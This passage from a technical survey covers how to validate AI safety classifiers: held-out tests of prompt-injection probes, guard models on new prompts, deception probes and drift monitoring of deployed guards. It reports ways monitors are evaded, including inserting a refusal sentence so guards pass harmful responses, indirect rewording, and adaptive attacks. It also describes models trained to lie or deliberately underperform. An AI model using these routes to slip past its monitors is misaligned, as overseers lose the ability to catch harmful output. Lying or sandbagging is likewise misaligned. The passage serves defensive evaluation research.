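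Accuracy on some datasets changed much more than the average, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Both datasets contain only attacks, and the threshold stayed at 0.5. The removal may therefore have moved the scores up or down without changing how well the probe ranks attacks above benign prompts.

Removing the directions was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried:

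| Remedy | Change on held-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Training against a dataset classifier, so that activations reveal less about the source | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by 1/(dataset size) | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by 1/√(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing the two classes | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Setting the 22 flagged features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

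None came close to closing the gap, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause it. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) goes further, citing the earlier study as finding that these shortcuts do not account for the gap. The evidence is too weak to support that, because after Fomin zeroed 14 features, the probe still had more than 130,000 others, many of which could identify the source just as well.

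Even a probe that learned no shortcuts may do worse on a held-out dataset, because holding it out removes its attacks as well as its style, and a probe can't be expected to recognize a kind of attack it has never seen. Fomin's results for AdvBench and HarmBench, which both consist of plain harmful requests, fit this explanation. Accuracy on the two averaged 71.1% when one of them remained in the training data and 44.6% when both were missing. LLMail showed the opposite pattern, with the probe doing 9.9 points better on it when the other two sets of indirect injections were also missing.

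A validator could separate the two explanations by training on new examples of the missing attack, written in a different style and paired with benign texts in that style. If accuracy on the held-out dataset recovers, the original training data lacked examples of the attack. If it doesn't, the problem is more likely to be the held-out dataset's style or labelling rule.

### Single-class datasets and pooled scores

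Fomin's AUC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scores may not be on the same scale. Suppose one probe gives its held-out attacks 0.9 and its benign texts 0.6, while another gives its attacks 0.5 and its benign texts 0.1. Each ranks its own dataset perfectly, but after pooling, attacks at 0.5 fall below benign texts at 0.6. With equal numbers in each group, the pooled AUC is 0.75. The five probes in ordinary cross-validation learn from nearly the same data, so pooling their scores barely lowers the AUC. Part of the 8.4-point gap may therefore come from pooling.

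Holding out single-class datasets can lower the pooled AUC. In Fomin's training data, 39% of prompts are malicious when BIPIA, which is 95% attacks, is held out, compared with 52% when Enron is held out. A classifier trained on a smaller share of attacks tends to give lower scores, so the attacks in BIPIA would score too low and the harmless emails in Enron too high.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, showed how strong this effect can be. When they held out one example at a time from random data, logistic regression averaged an AUC of 0.23, where a fair test would give 0.5. They correct for this by discarding training examples from the class opposite to the held-out example's until every run has the same class balance. Fomin instead gave the two classes equal total weight, which should remove most of this bias but not other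 differences in scale between the probes.

Pooling can't explain everything, though, because within a dataset that has both classes, all the scores come from one probe. The AUC within these datasets still ranged from 0.994 for SafeGuard to 0.655 for BIPIA. The probe trained without BIPIA was only a little better than chance at ranking BIPIA's injected texts above its clean ones.

Using a fixed threshold of 0.5 also lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and by less than one on Jayavibhav, compared with the best threshold for each. The threshold with the best F1 was 0.01 for BIPIA and Deepset but 0.73 for Jayavibhav. An operator could not have avoided this loss by choosing a better threshold, because finding the best one required labels from the held-out dataset.

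### Adding an instruction before reading the probe

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, published in October 2026, David and Fomin used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation to test a change to the probes that adds little computation. They added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe then used the activations at the end of the instruction. The model discards the instruction before it answers, so the reply to the user is unaffected.

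David and Fomin used 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain attacks. They compared the attacks in each of the nine with one shared pool of benign prompts, which gives an AUC even for datasets that contain only attacks. They acknowledge that the probes for different datasets can still differ in scale, so they rely on changes in AUC rather than its absolute level. The table shows the average change in AUC, in points, from adding each instruction.

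| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify as "A" or "B", with no meaning given | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as "malicious" or "benign" | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

For Llama and Gemma, asking for a classification improved AUC about equally whether or not the labels were meaningful. The labels mattered more at a strict threshold, which a validator who looked only at AUC would have missed. At a false-positive rate of 1%, meaningful labels raised Llama's average true-positive rate from 30.9% to 50.5%, while the labels "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.4 points.

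Results on individual datasets again differ widely from the averages. Telling Llama to read the message carefully raised the AUC on HarmBench from 80.9% to 88.4% but lowered it on Mosscap from 82.8% to 63.4%. With only nine datasets, one drop this large can cancel several improvements in the average. The study doesn't measure whether the instruction narrows the gap between cross-validation and held-out datasets. Even with the better instruction, Llama's probe missed about half of the attacks from held-out datasets at a 1% false-positive rate.

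### Guard models on public and new prompts

A validator usually can't retrain someone else's guard model with one of its training datasets left out, but can instead test the model on prompts it can't have seen. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

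The two sets have very different shares of benign prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are benign, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard that lets nearly everything through looks much better on the public set for this reason alone. Young's totals make it possible to estimate the true-positive rates:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
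|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29% to 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19% to 27% |

The ranges cover every possibility from none to all ten of the new benign prompts being classified correctly. Llama Guard's 26-point drop almost disappears because it caught few harmful prompts in either set, but Qwen3Guard's drop is real.

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have learned the public benchmarks during training, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. The new prompts are also harder. Many public prompts are open requests for something harmful, such as malware, while the new ones are framed as research or business. In one, a supposed vendor asks how to access the company's vendor database. Some of these might reasonably count as harmless under a guard's own policy. Young also wrote the prompts to test styles of attack that seemed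 likely to succeed.

Wording alone can produce a drop of this size. In Karne's experiment, described earlier, Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of blunt requests but only 40% of indirect ones with the same intent. Contamination could still contribute. A better test would separate the two effects by using new prompts as blunt as the public ones, and public prompts rewritten in the new style. If the guard failed on the new blunt prompts, contamination would be the more likely cause.

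*GuardNet* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about memorization from a larger drop. A detector from the company ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on the harmful requests of JailbreakBench. But the detector probably failed on JailbreakBench because ProtectAI built it for a different task, detecting prompt injections. In Fomin's tests, it flagged 100% of password-extraction attempts and 0% of plain harmful requests.

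Liu separated memorization from format more directly than Young did, by testing seen and unseen attacks in the same format. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. Liu inserted all 62 into the same kind of tool output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with the other nine. Having seen the attacks did not help when the surrounding text was new, though nine unseen attacks are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

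### What a small gap leaves open

A classifier can have a small gap because it does badly everywhere. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B had the smallest gap in Young's comparison but was still wrong on half of the new prompts.

Even if both scores are high and the gap between them is small, the classifier may not resist an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the classifier's decisions. The attacks in a held-out dataset are fixed. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of them, and an attacker can submit 20 variations that each have an independent 10% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. Fomin recommends testing separately with adaptive attacks, and cites Nasr and colleagues, who used them to bypass twelve published defences.

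The gap also doesn't predict accuracy on real traffic. If the datasets all resemble each other, holding one out is too easy a test. If they are unlike the traffic, the result can be too high or too low. At the same threshold, Fomin's probe flagged 0.4% of the benign instructions in Dolly and 17.4% of the emails in Enron, both unseen in training. An average over such datasets is a poor predictor of a particular company's false alarms.

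Liu's results show that such an estimate can be far off. Version 2 of ProtectAI's detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails and 0.5% of web pages. It flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The ranking of 15 detectors by false-positive rate was similar on the two agent benchmarks (Kendall's τ = 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their ranking by attacks caught was not (τ = 0.28). An agent's developer can therefore learn more about false alarms from a few hundred of the agent's own harmless tool outputs than from many datasets of ordinary prose.

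## Checking classifiers that judge outputs

A response classifier receives a prompt and a model's answer and should judge the answer. It may use the prompt as a shortcut, because harmful answers usually follow harmful requests. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how badly that shortcut can fail. They sent about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and used an LLM judge to label the 41,944 resulting prompt-response pairs. About 53% of the prompts had a malicious label, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, and the two labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs. The gap is partly due to definitions, since many of the "malicious" prompts were injections and not requests for harmful help. But models also differed on the same prompt. Of the 509 prompts that drew at least one harmful response, 159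 drew one from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven.

The way developers generate responses can also reveal the label. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often collect harmless responses from models trained to refuse and harmful ones from models without that training. Any pattern typical of either model's responses, such as their usual opening or length, then predicts the label. If every model supplied both kinds of response, a validator can hold out the models one at a time, as with datasets. If each supplied only one kind, the validator needs new responses.

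### Keeping all responses to a question together

Jeon and colleagues' classifiers could have scored well on a random split by memorizing questions, as described earlier. For the prompts they ran under every configuration, they had about 99 responses per question, so a random 80/20 split would have left each test response with about 80 others to the same question in the training set.

The counts from Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues give an idea of how much a classifier could gain. Consider a rule that ignores the response and flags a pair whenever any other model answered the same prompt harmfully. It misses the 159 harmful responses that were the only ones for their prompt and catches the other 1,376 of 1,535, or 90%. It also flags about 2,000 of the 40,400 harmless responses, or 5%. Its AUC is

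½ (1 + 0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.92,

although it never uses the response. On a new prompt it has nothing to look up, and its AUC is 0.5.

Jeon and colleagues prevented this by using a grouped split, and they kept the share of harmful responses similar across folds. They did not report a score for a random split, so the study doesn't show how large the leak would have been.

### Controls for a classifier that can't be retrained

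Validators can check a purchased guard model or a prompted commercial LLM by shuffling its verdicts or changing its inputs, even though they can't shuffle its training labels. These checks need a few hundred human-labeled responses, including several to each prompt.

| Check | Worrying result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Permute the verdicts across all responses | real agreement with the human labels is no higher than permuted agreement | no evidence that the verdicts are related to harm |
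| Permute the verdicts only among responses to the same prompt | the same | no evidence that the classifier tells harmful and harmless answers to one prompt apart |
| Exchange responses between prompts | the verdict stays with the prompt | the classifier judges the request |
| Blank out the response | the score barely falls | the prompt is enough to produce the score |
| Blank out the prompt | the score barely falls | the data don't test whether the classifier uses context |
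| Submit an uninformative response | the classifier flags it after a harmful prompt | the classifier judges the request |

The second permutation matters because a classifier can pass the first by judging prompts rather than responses. Suppose people label 40 of 200 responses harmful, with ten responses to each of 20 prompts. A guard flags all ten responses to four of the prompts and no others, and 25 of the 40 flagged responses are harmful. If the verdicts were unrelated to the labels, the expected overlap would be 40 × 40 / 200 = 8, so the guard looks far better than chance. But permuting its verdicts within each prompt always leaves the overlap at 25, because all ten verdicts for a prompt are the same. The guard has therefore shown no ability to distinguish harmful from harmless responses to the same prompt.

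Exchanging responses between prompts tests the same thing more directly. The validator might attach a bread recipe to a request for malware, and the malware to a request for a bread recipe. A response usually keeps its correct verdict after the exchange, but some answers, such as "Yes, that dose is enough", are harmful only in context, so people need to label the exchanged pairs too. The mismatch itself may also affect the guard's verdict, and the validator can estimate this effect by exchanging responses among harmless prompts.

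Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues tested five classifiers without showing them the response, first as released and then after fine-tuning on full prompt-response pairs. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score 0.036, the share of pairs that are harmful.

| Classifier | As released, prompt only | As released, with response | Fine-tuned, prompt only | Fine-tuned, with response |
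|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI DeBERTa | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| LAYA | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| WildGuard | 0.041 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |

ProtectAI's detector was built for prompts, and adding the response hardly helped it until it was fine-tuned. After fine-tuning, four of the classifiers reached more than half of their full score from the prompt alone. Some prompts really are more likely to draw harmful answers, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But a score of 0.683 should be compared with 0.444, not 0.036. Llama Guard's 0.052 is harder to interpret. The other classifiers' results show that the prompts contain useful information, so Llama Guard may have learned to depend on the response, or a missing response may have been an unfamiliar input.

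To test a guard on an uninformative response, the validator can submit an empty string or a remark about the weather. Either would count as safe under most policies, whatever the prompt. For example, *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese safety questions, labels three empty responses safe because they give no harmful help. Passing this check is weak evidence, since a guard that labels all short texts safe would also pass.

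Testers can also vary the policy given to a prompted judge. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) includes runs with no definition of safety and others with an absurd definition about ball sports. If a judge's verdicts stay the same under the absurd definition, it is applying a built-in notion of harm instead of the policy in its prompt.

Without human labels, a validator can still check whether a judge reacts to a known difference. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall et al., 2026) compared safety-trained models with copies whose ability to refuse had been removed. An "auditor" model questioned each one in Norwegian, and a judge model scored the conversations. With the more capable auditors and judges, the scores separated the two versions with AUCs between 0.89 and 1.00. The model under test explained more of the variation in scores (partial η² of 0.52) than the auditor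 (0.28) or the judge (0.25). However, of the conversations GPT-5 rated as severe failures, the smallest judge rated 44% as minor failures or passes.

Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that this contrast tests only differences that come from refusal training. A judge that only recognized refusals could pass it.

### Refusal wording in guard models

Feng and colleagues found that many guard models rely partly on refusal wording. They began with the training data. WildGuardMix, the training set for WildGuard, contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. All 10,651 refusals among these are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, the training set for the GuardReasoner family of guards, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A rule that labels every refusal unharmful and everything else harmful would be right on 89% of the WildGuardMix responses and 93% of those in GR-Train.

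The rule fails when a response contains both a refusal and harmful content, as when a model declines and then gives the instructions anyway. To test whether guards make this mistake, Feng and colleagues inserted a short, conventional refusal sentence into harmful responses and changed nothing else. They tried three such sentences and counted a failure if at least one changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they inserted three sentences that were not refusals.

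They tested nine guard variants from six families. The table shows percentages of 282 harmful WildGuardTest responses, each with the added sentence at the start.

| Guard model | Caught before the change | Lost after a refusal sentence | Lost after a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
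| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard lost more than half of the responses it had caught. For the larger Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models, most of the loss also occurred with control sentences, so refusal wording accounted for only about two percentage points. The position of the sentence also mattered. On a second test set, Aegis2, WildGuard lost 59.4% of harmful responses when the sentence came at the end, and Llama Guard 3 1B lost 39.1%, although it had caught only 48.7% before. In the three model families with two sizes, the smaller model lost an average of 6 to 7 percentage points more.

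The effect seems to depend on the expression of a refusal rather than on single words. When Feng and colleagues built up a sentence from fragments, WildGuard failed more often as the refusal became more complete, and a fragment with no refusal in it caused no failures. Five of the guards also give a separate verdict on whether the model refused. When their harm verdict changed, the refusal verdict changed with it in only 19% to 66% of cases, so the guards were not simply mistaking the whole response for a refusal.

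The two Nemotron guards, which were among the least affected, were trained on Aegis2 data. Its developers had added 5,200 synthetic safe responses that explain harms, redirect the conversation or offer other help, which makes the safe responses more varied. This fits the training-data explanation, but the guards also differ in their base models and training methods. A stronger test would be to train the same guard twice, once with examples that combine a refusal with harmful content and once without them.

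Feng and colleagues did not retrain the guards. They looked for the internal components that produce the mistake and switched them off:

1. Collect up to 300 training examples in which a refusal sentence changes a correct "harmful" verdict, plus 150 ordinary refusals and compliant answers.
2. Freeze the guard and attach a learned on/off switch to each attention head and each neuron.
3. Train the switches so that the retained components give the correct verdicts and the removed components, run on their own, reproduce the mistakes.
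4. Permanently set the removed components to zero.

The switches minimize

10 · *L*(retained, correct verdicts) + *L*(removed, mistaken verdicts) + 10 · (size of the removed part),

where *L* is the prediction error. The last term keeps the removed part small, and it came to between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components.

Across the seven repaired guards, the failure rate with the sentence at the start fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on WildGuardTest and from 20.4% to 4.1% on Aegis2. It also fell on average when the sentence was in the middle or at the end, although the switches were trained only on sentences at the start. F1 on unchanged WildGuardTest responses stayed almost the same (75.3% before, 75.0% after), and the guards still recognized real refusals.

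After the repair, GuardReasoner 1B still failed on 11.7% of the responses. The tests also reused the three refusal sentences from training, so other wordings might still fool the repaired guards. Some of the improvement may come from guards flagging more responses of every kind, harmful or not. Llama Guard 3 1B caught 77.3% of harmful WildGuardTest responses after the repair, up from 64.2%, but its F1 fell, which implies that its precision dropped from about 70% to 56%. A guard that flags too little can also have a low failure rate, because only responses it first catches can count as failures. When Feng and colleagues only removed neurons from WildGuard, failures at the start fell to zero, but the guard then caught only 30% of harmful responses.

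### When truth and obedience have the same label

Probes for truth and deception have a similar problem, because an honest model's true answer is usually also the answer that its instructions call for. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game to separate the two. A system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings the prompt defines. In this example, L stands for 0 and K for 1:

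| Property | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Answer that the task prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Letter for that answer | K | L |

A developer who wants a truth probe might train it on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. In those conversations the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so the labels can't determine which of them the probe learns. In conversations with rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so any such probe's AUC for detecting the prescribed answer is exactly 1 minus its AUC for detecting truth.

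Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, but 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The model's activations still contained the true bit, since a new probe trained on allies and rivals together had an AUC of 1.000 for it. The first probe's low AUC therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The result was the same in three training runs.

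Three controls keep the properties apart:

- **Random letters.** The game redraws the two letters and their meanings in every trial, so a probe can't learn the answer from the output symbol.
- **Mixed training data.** With both allies and rivals in the training set, the true bit and the prescribed answer differ in about half of the examples.
- **A frozen probe.** When Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the instruction to deceive and trained a new probe for each, the AUCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on another version and then left unchanged, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, though both were perfect on allies.

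The instruction itself can take the place of the lie when developers train a probe on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. If the model lies at rate *d*₀ after an honest instruction and *d*₁ after a deceptive one, the label "told to deceive" matches the label "lied" in a share

½ [(1 − *d*₀) + *d*₁]

of a balanced dataset. For *d*₀ = 0.05 and *d*₁ = 0.95 this is 95%, which leaves few examples that could teach the probe the difference. In one of Jayabahu's controls, the responses did not state the bit at all, so none was more of a lie than another, and probes still separated the two instructions. A validator should therefore test on cases in which the model disobeyed. *Rift* (2026) has a plainer version of the fault. Its probes transferred perfectly from lies about history to lies about geography and science, but every lie came from the same role-play template and every honest answer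 from a short, direct question.

Jayabahu's mixed probe had about twice as many training examples as the ally probe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. The mixed probe also needs labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that hasn't been caught lying. And because the prompt states the bit, the probe may have found a copy of the input rather than a belief. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model trained by reinforcement learning mastered that version of the game.

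### Whether deception probes generalize

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained the best-known deception probe on honest and deceptive instructions in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Jayabahu cites AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probe on new scenarios, but its developers called its performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

Later tests support that caution. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors, including this probe. When a prompt led the model to lie, all four worked better on the more capable of the 31 models tested. When training had taught the model to lie, the two probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that could see the model's written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Its advantage comes partly from the test's design, because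 the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm that the models knew they were lying.

Fine-tuning a whole model as a detector did not solve the problem either. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained Gemma-3 models to say whether a conversation contained a lie (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, 2026). The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Transfer depended on how similar the types of lie were on the surface. For example, a detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

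Wording can also explain a high score. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Of the 139 lies by Llama-3.3-70B, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations. The paper then considers only replies that consist of the same single sentence, of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, directions built from role-played liars and honest characters did no better than random directions for Llama and Qwen.

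A direction built to measure knowledge did better. It contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same denial. It separated the identical replies clearly on two of four models and narrowly on a third. It may still partly reflect differences between the questions themselves, because a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time. At thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, all six detectors in the final comparison missed more than half of the lies on every model.

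Smith and Chughtai (2025), one of whom helped develop the original probe, argue that such failures are as hard to interpret as successes because researchers lack confirmed examples of strategic deception. A model trained to say something false may do so by reflex, and a model playing a liar may only be following instructions. Hopkins and colleagues ran into this problem when a second judge with more information changed about 25% of their labels. Cooney and colleagues partly answer the objection. They checked that their 13 trained models held the beliefs they denied, and the probes still did badly.

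Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, recommend giving up on a universal deception probe. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in their probes' performance. The best single probe improved AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 figure is an upper limit because they chose those probes after seeing the results. An operator would have to know in advance which type of deception to expect.

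## Watching for shift in live traffic

After a safety classifier is deployed, live traffic can drift away from its validation data. Leong points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until someone labels the traffic, which may take days or weeks. In the meantime, the operator can monitor the classifier's inputs and scores and label a sample when they change.

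### The monitoring procedure

1. Collect a reference sample of traffic from a period when people had checked the classifier's error rates, and freeze it.
2. Choose what to compare with it. The classifier's scores are cheap and suit a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Embeddings or activations suit the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) or a discriminator, and can reveal changes that the scores hide.
3. Choose a window, such as the last 100 or 1,000 texts. A short window reacts sooner, and a long one can detect smaller changes.
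4. Run the monitor on many stretches of traffic without known shift, each as long as the planned monitoring period. Record the highest value of the statistic in each stretch, and set the alarm at a high percentile of these maxima.
5. Measure the false-alarm rate on further stretches that played no part in step 4.
6. When the alarm sounds, label a random sample of the recent traffic under the deployer's policy and compare the classifier's error rates with the earlier ones.
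7. Adjust the classifier's threshold, retrain it, or accept the change. Then collect a new reference sample and start again.

The operator should also label a small random sample on a fixed schedule, because the labelling rule can change without affecting the inputs or scores.

Freezing the reference matters because, if it moves with the traffic, a slow change may not raise an alarm. But over a long deployment, ordinary drift can repeatedly set off a monitor with a frozen reference, so Leong recommends a rolling reference in that case. As a compromise, the operator could update the reference only after labelling a sample of the new traffic.

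The number of reference scores also matters. In one of Leong's experiments, shifted prompts gradually rose to 30% of each stream. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with 100 reference scores and in all 10 with 500. The larger reference reduced chance differences between the two samples, so the alarm threshold could fall from 0.292 to 0.187.

### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

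False alarms accumulate when an operator repeats a test, as with the twelve permutation tests described earlier. Thirty independent daily tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³⁰).

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect on a monitor that compared an LLM judge's scores with human ratings. After every new comparison, the monitor repeated a test at the 5% significance level on a rolling window. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed, and on 67% in a second dataset. A sequential test on the same data raised false alarms on 3%.

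A fixed threshold on a discriminator's AUC causes more false alarms on small batches, because chance affects them more. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records without any shift and raised an alarm whenever the AUC reached 0.6. On average, false alarms occurred on 3 days with 50 records a day, 1 day with 100, and none with 500. But the discriminator also missed most real changes, raising an alarm on at most 46% of days after a shift in people's ages. The simulation used one dataset and five random seeds, so these figures are only a rough guide.

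A Bonferroni correction for 30 daily tests lowers the threshold to about 0.0017 per test, which controls false alarms but makes small shifts harder to detect. The correction is especially conservative when the windows overlap, because their results are strongly correlated. Calibrating on the maximum over a whole stretch, as in step 4, accounts for the overlap, but the resulting false-alarm rate applies only to a monitoring period of the same length.

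### Sequential tests

A sequential test lets the operator check the result after every text and stop at any time. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test as a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

The test first turns each new score into a p-value, the share of comparison scores that are at least as high, with the new score included and ties broken at random. Without a shift, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each text by

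1 + ε(*p* − 0.5),

where it must choose ε from −1, 0 and 1 before it sees *p*. With ε = −1 it bets on small p-values. A p-value of 0.05 then multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the factor is 1 on average, so no betting strategy can expect to gain. Ville's inequality then gives

P(the wealth ever reaches *c*) ≤ 1/*c*.

An operator who raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. If new attacks produced consecutive p-values of 0.05, a test that had a wealth of 1 and was already betting on small p-values would reach 20 at the ninth text.

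The guarantee requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before. A frozen reference sample breaks this condition slightly. If its scores happen to be slightly lower than those of ordinary traffic, every later p-value is biased in the same direction, and the wealth can grow without any shift. Adding each text to the comparison set after scoring it makes the p-values independent, but shifted texts then gradually enter the set too. Leong estimated the effect of an imperfect reference on a similar betting test for the average score. Over simulated streams of 500 texts, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% when the test used the true average, 1.0% to 4.5% when it estimated the average from 500 scores, and 0.2% to 2.2% when it used 2,000 scores.

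The guarantee also ends at the first alarm. *What Changed?* (2026) notes that after a reset, the operator has to spread the permitted error over all the restarts. For example, the first run might have a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the second 1.25%, the third 0.625%, and so on, totaling less than 5%. The alarm would sound when wealth reached 40 in the first run, 80 in the second and 160 in the third.

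Sequential tests can take longer than windowed monitors to detect a shift. When Leong gave a betting test and a windowed Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor the same 500 reference scores, the betting test needed 35.7 texts on average to detect an abrupt shift and the windowed monitor needed 27.5. A well-calibrated windowed monitor may therefore be the better choice for a deployment with a fixed review date.

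### Leong's test on four safety classifiers

Leong ran the windowed monitor on the scores of four safety classifiers. Two were small fine-tuned DeBERTa models, and the other two were the guard models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 from one of five shifted collections. Leong used 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 texts, for a total of 800 runs. The alarm threshold was the 97th percentile of the maxima from 50 streams without a shift.

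The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of runs, meaning that it raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a paired stream of harmless prompts. The mean delay was 39.7 texts with a window of 100. The table shows the mean delay in successful runs for both window sizes combined.

| Shifted prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
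| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long conversations | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run. All 106 unsuccessful runs had a false alarm, either before the shift or on the paired stream, so the 86.8% reflects false alarms rather than missed shifts.

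These results don't show that the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and the shifted prompts were mostly harmful, so a classifier that worked perfectly would give the shifted prompts higher scores and set off the alarm. DeBERTa's short delay on public jailbreaks may mean it classified them correctly as harmful. To test for lost accuracy, an experiment would have to keep the share of harmful prompts constant and compare the alarms with the classifier's errors.

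Some of the collections also contained something other than the intended shift. The classifiers received only the first 1,000 characters of each long conversation. In 200 of the 300 conversations the harmful passage came later, so in those 200 the monitor was reacting to the harmless text before it. Between 14% and 20% of the paraphrases Leong checked were refusals by the model that was supposed to write them.

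The false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. With only 50 calibration streams, the 97th percentile depends on two or three of the highest values, so the thresholds are imprecise. The calibration and control streams also shared prompts, so they weren't fully independent.

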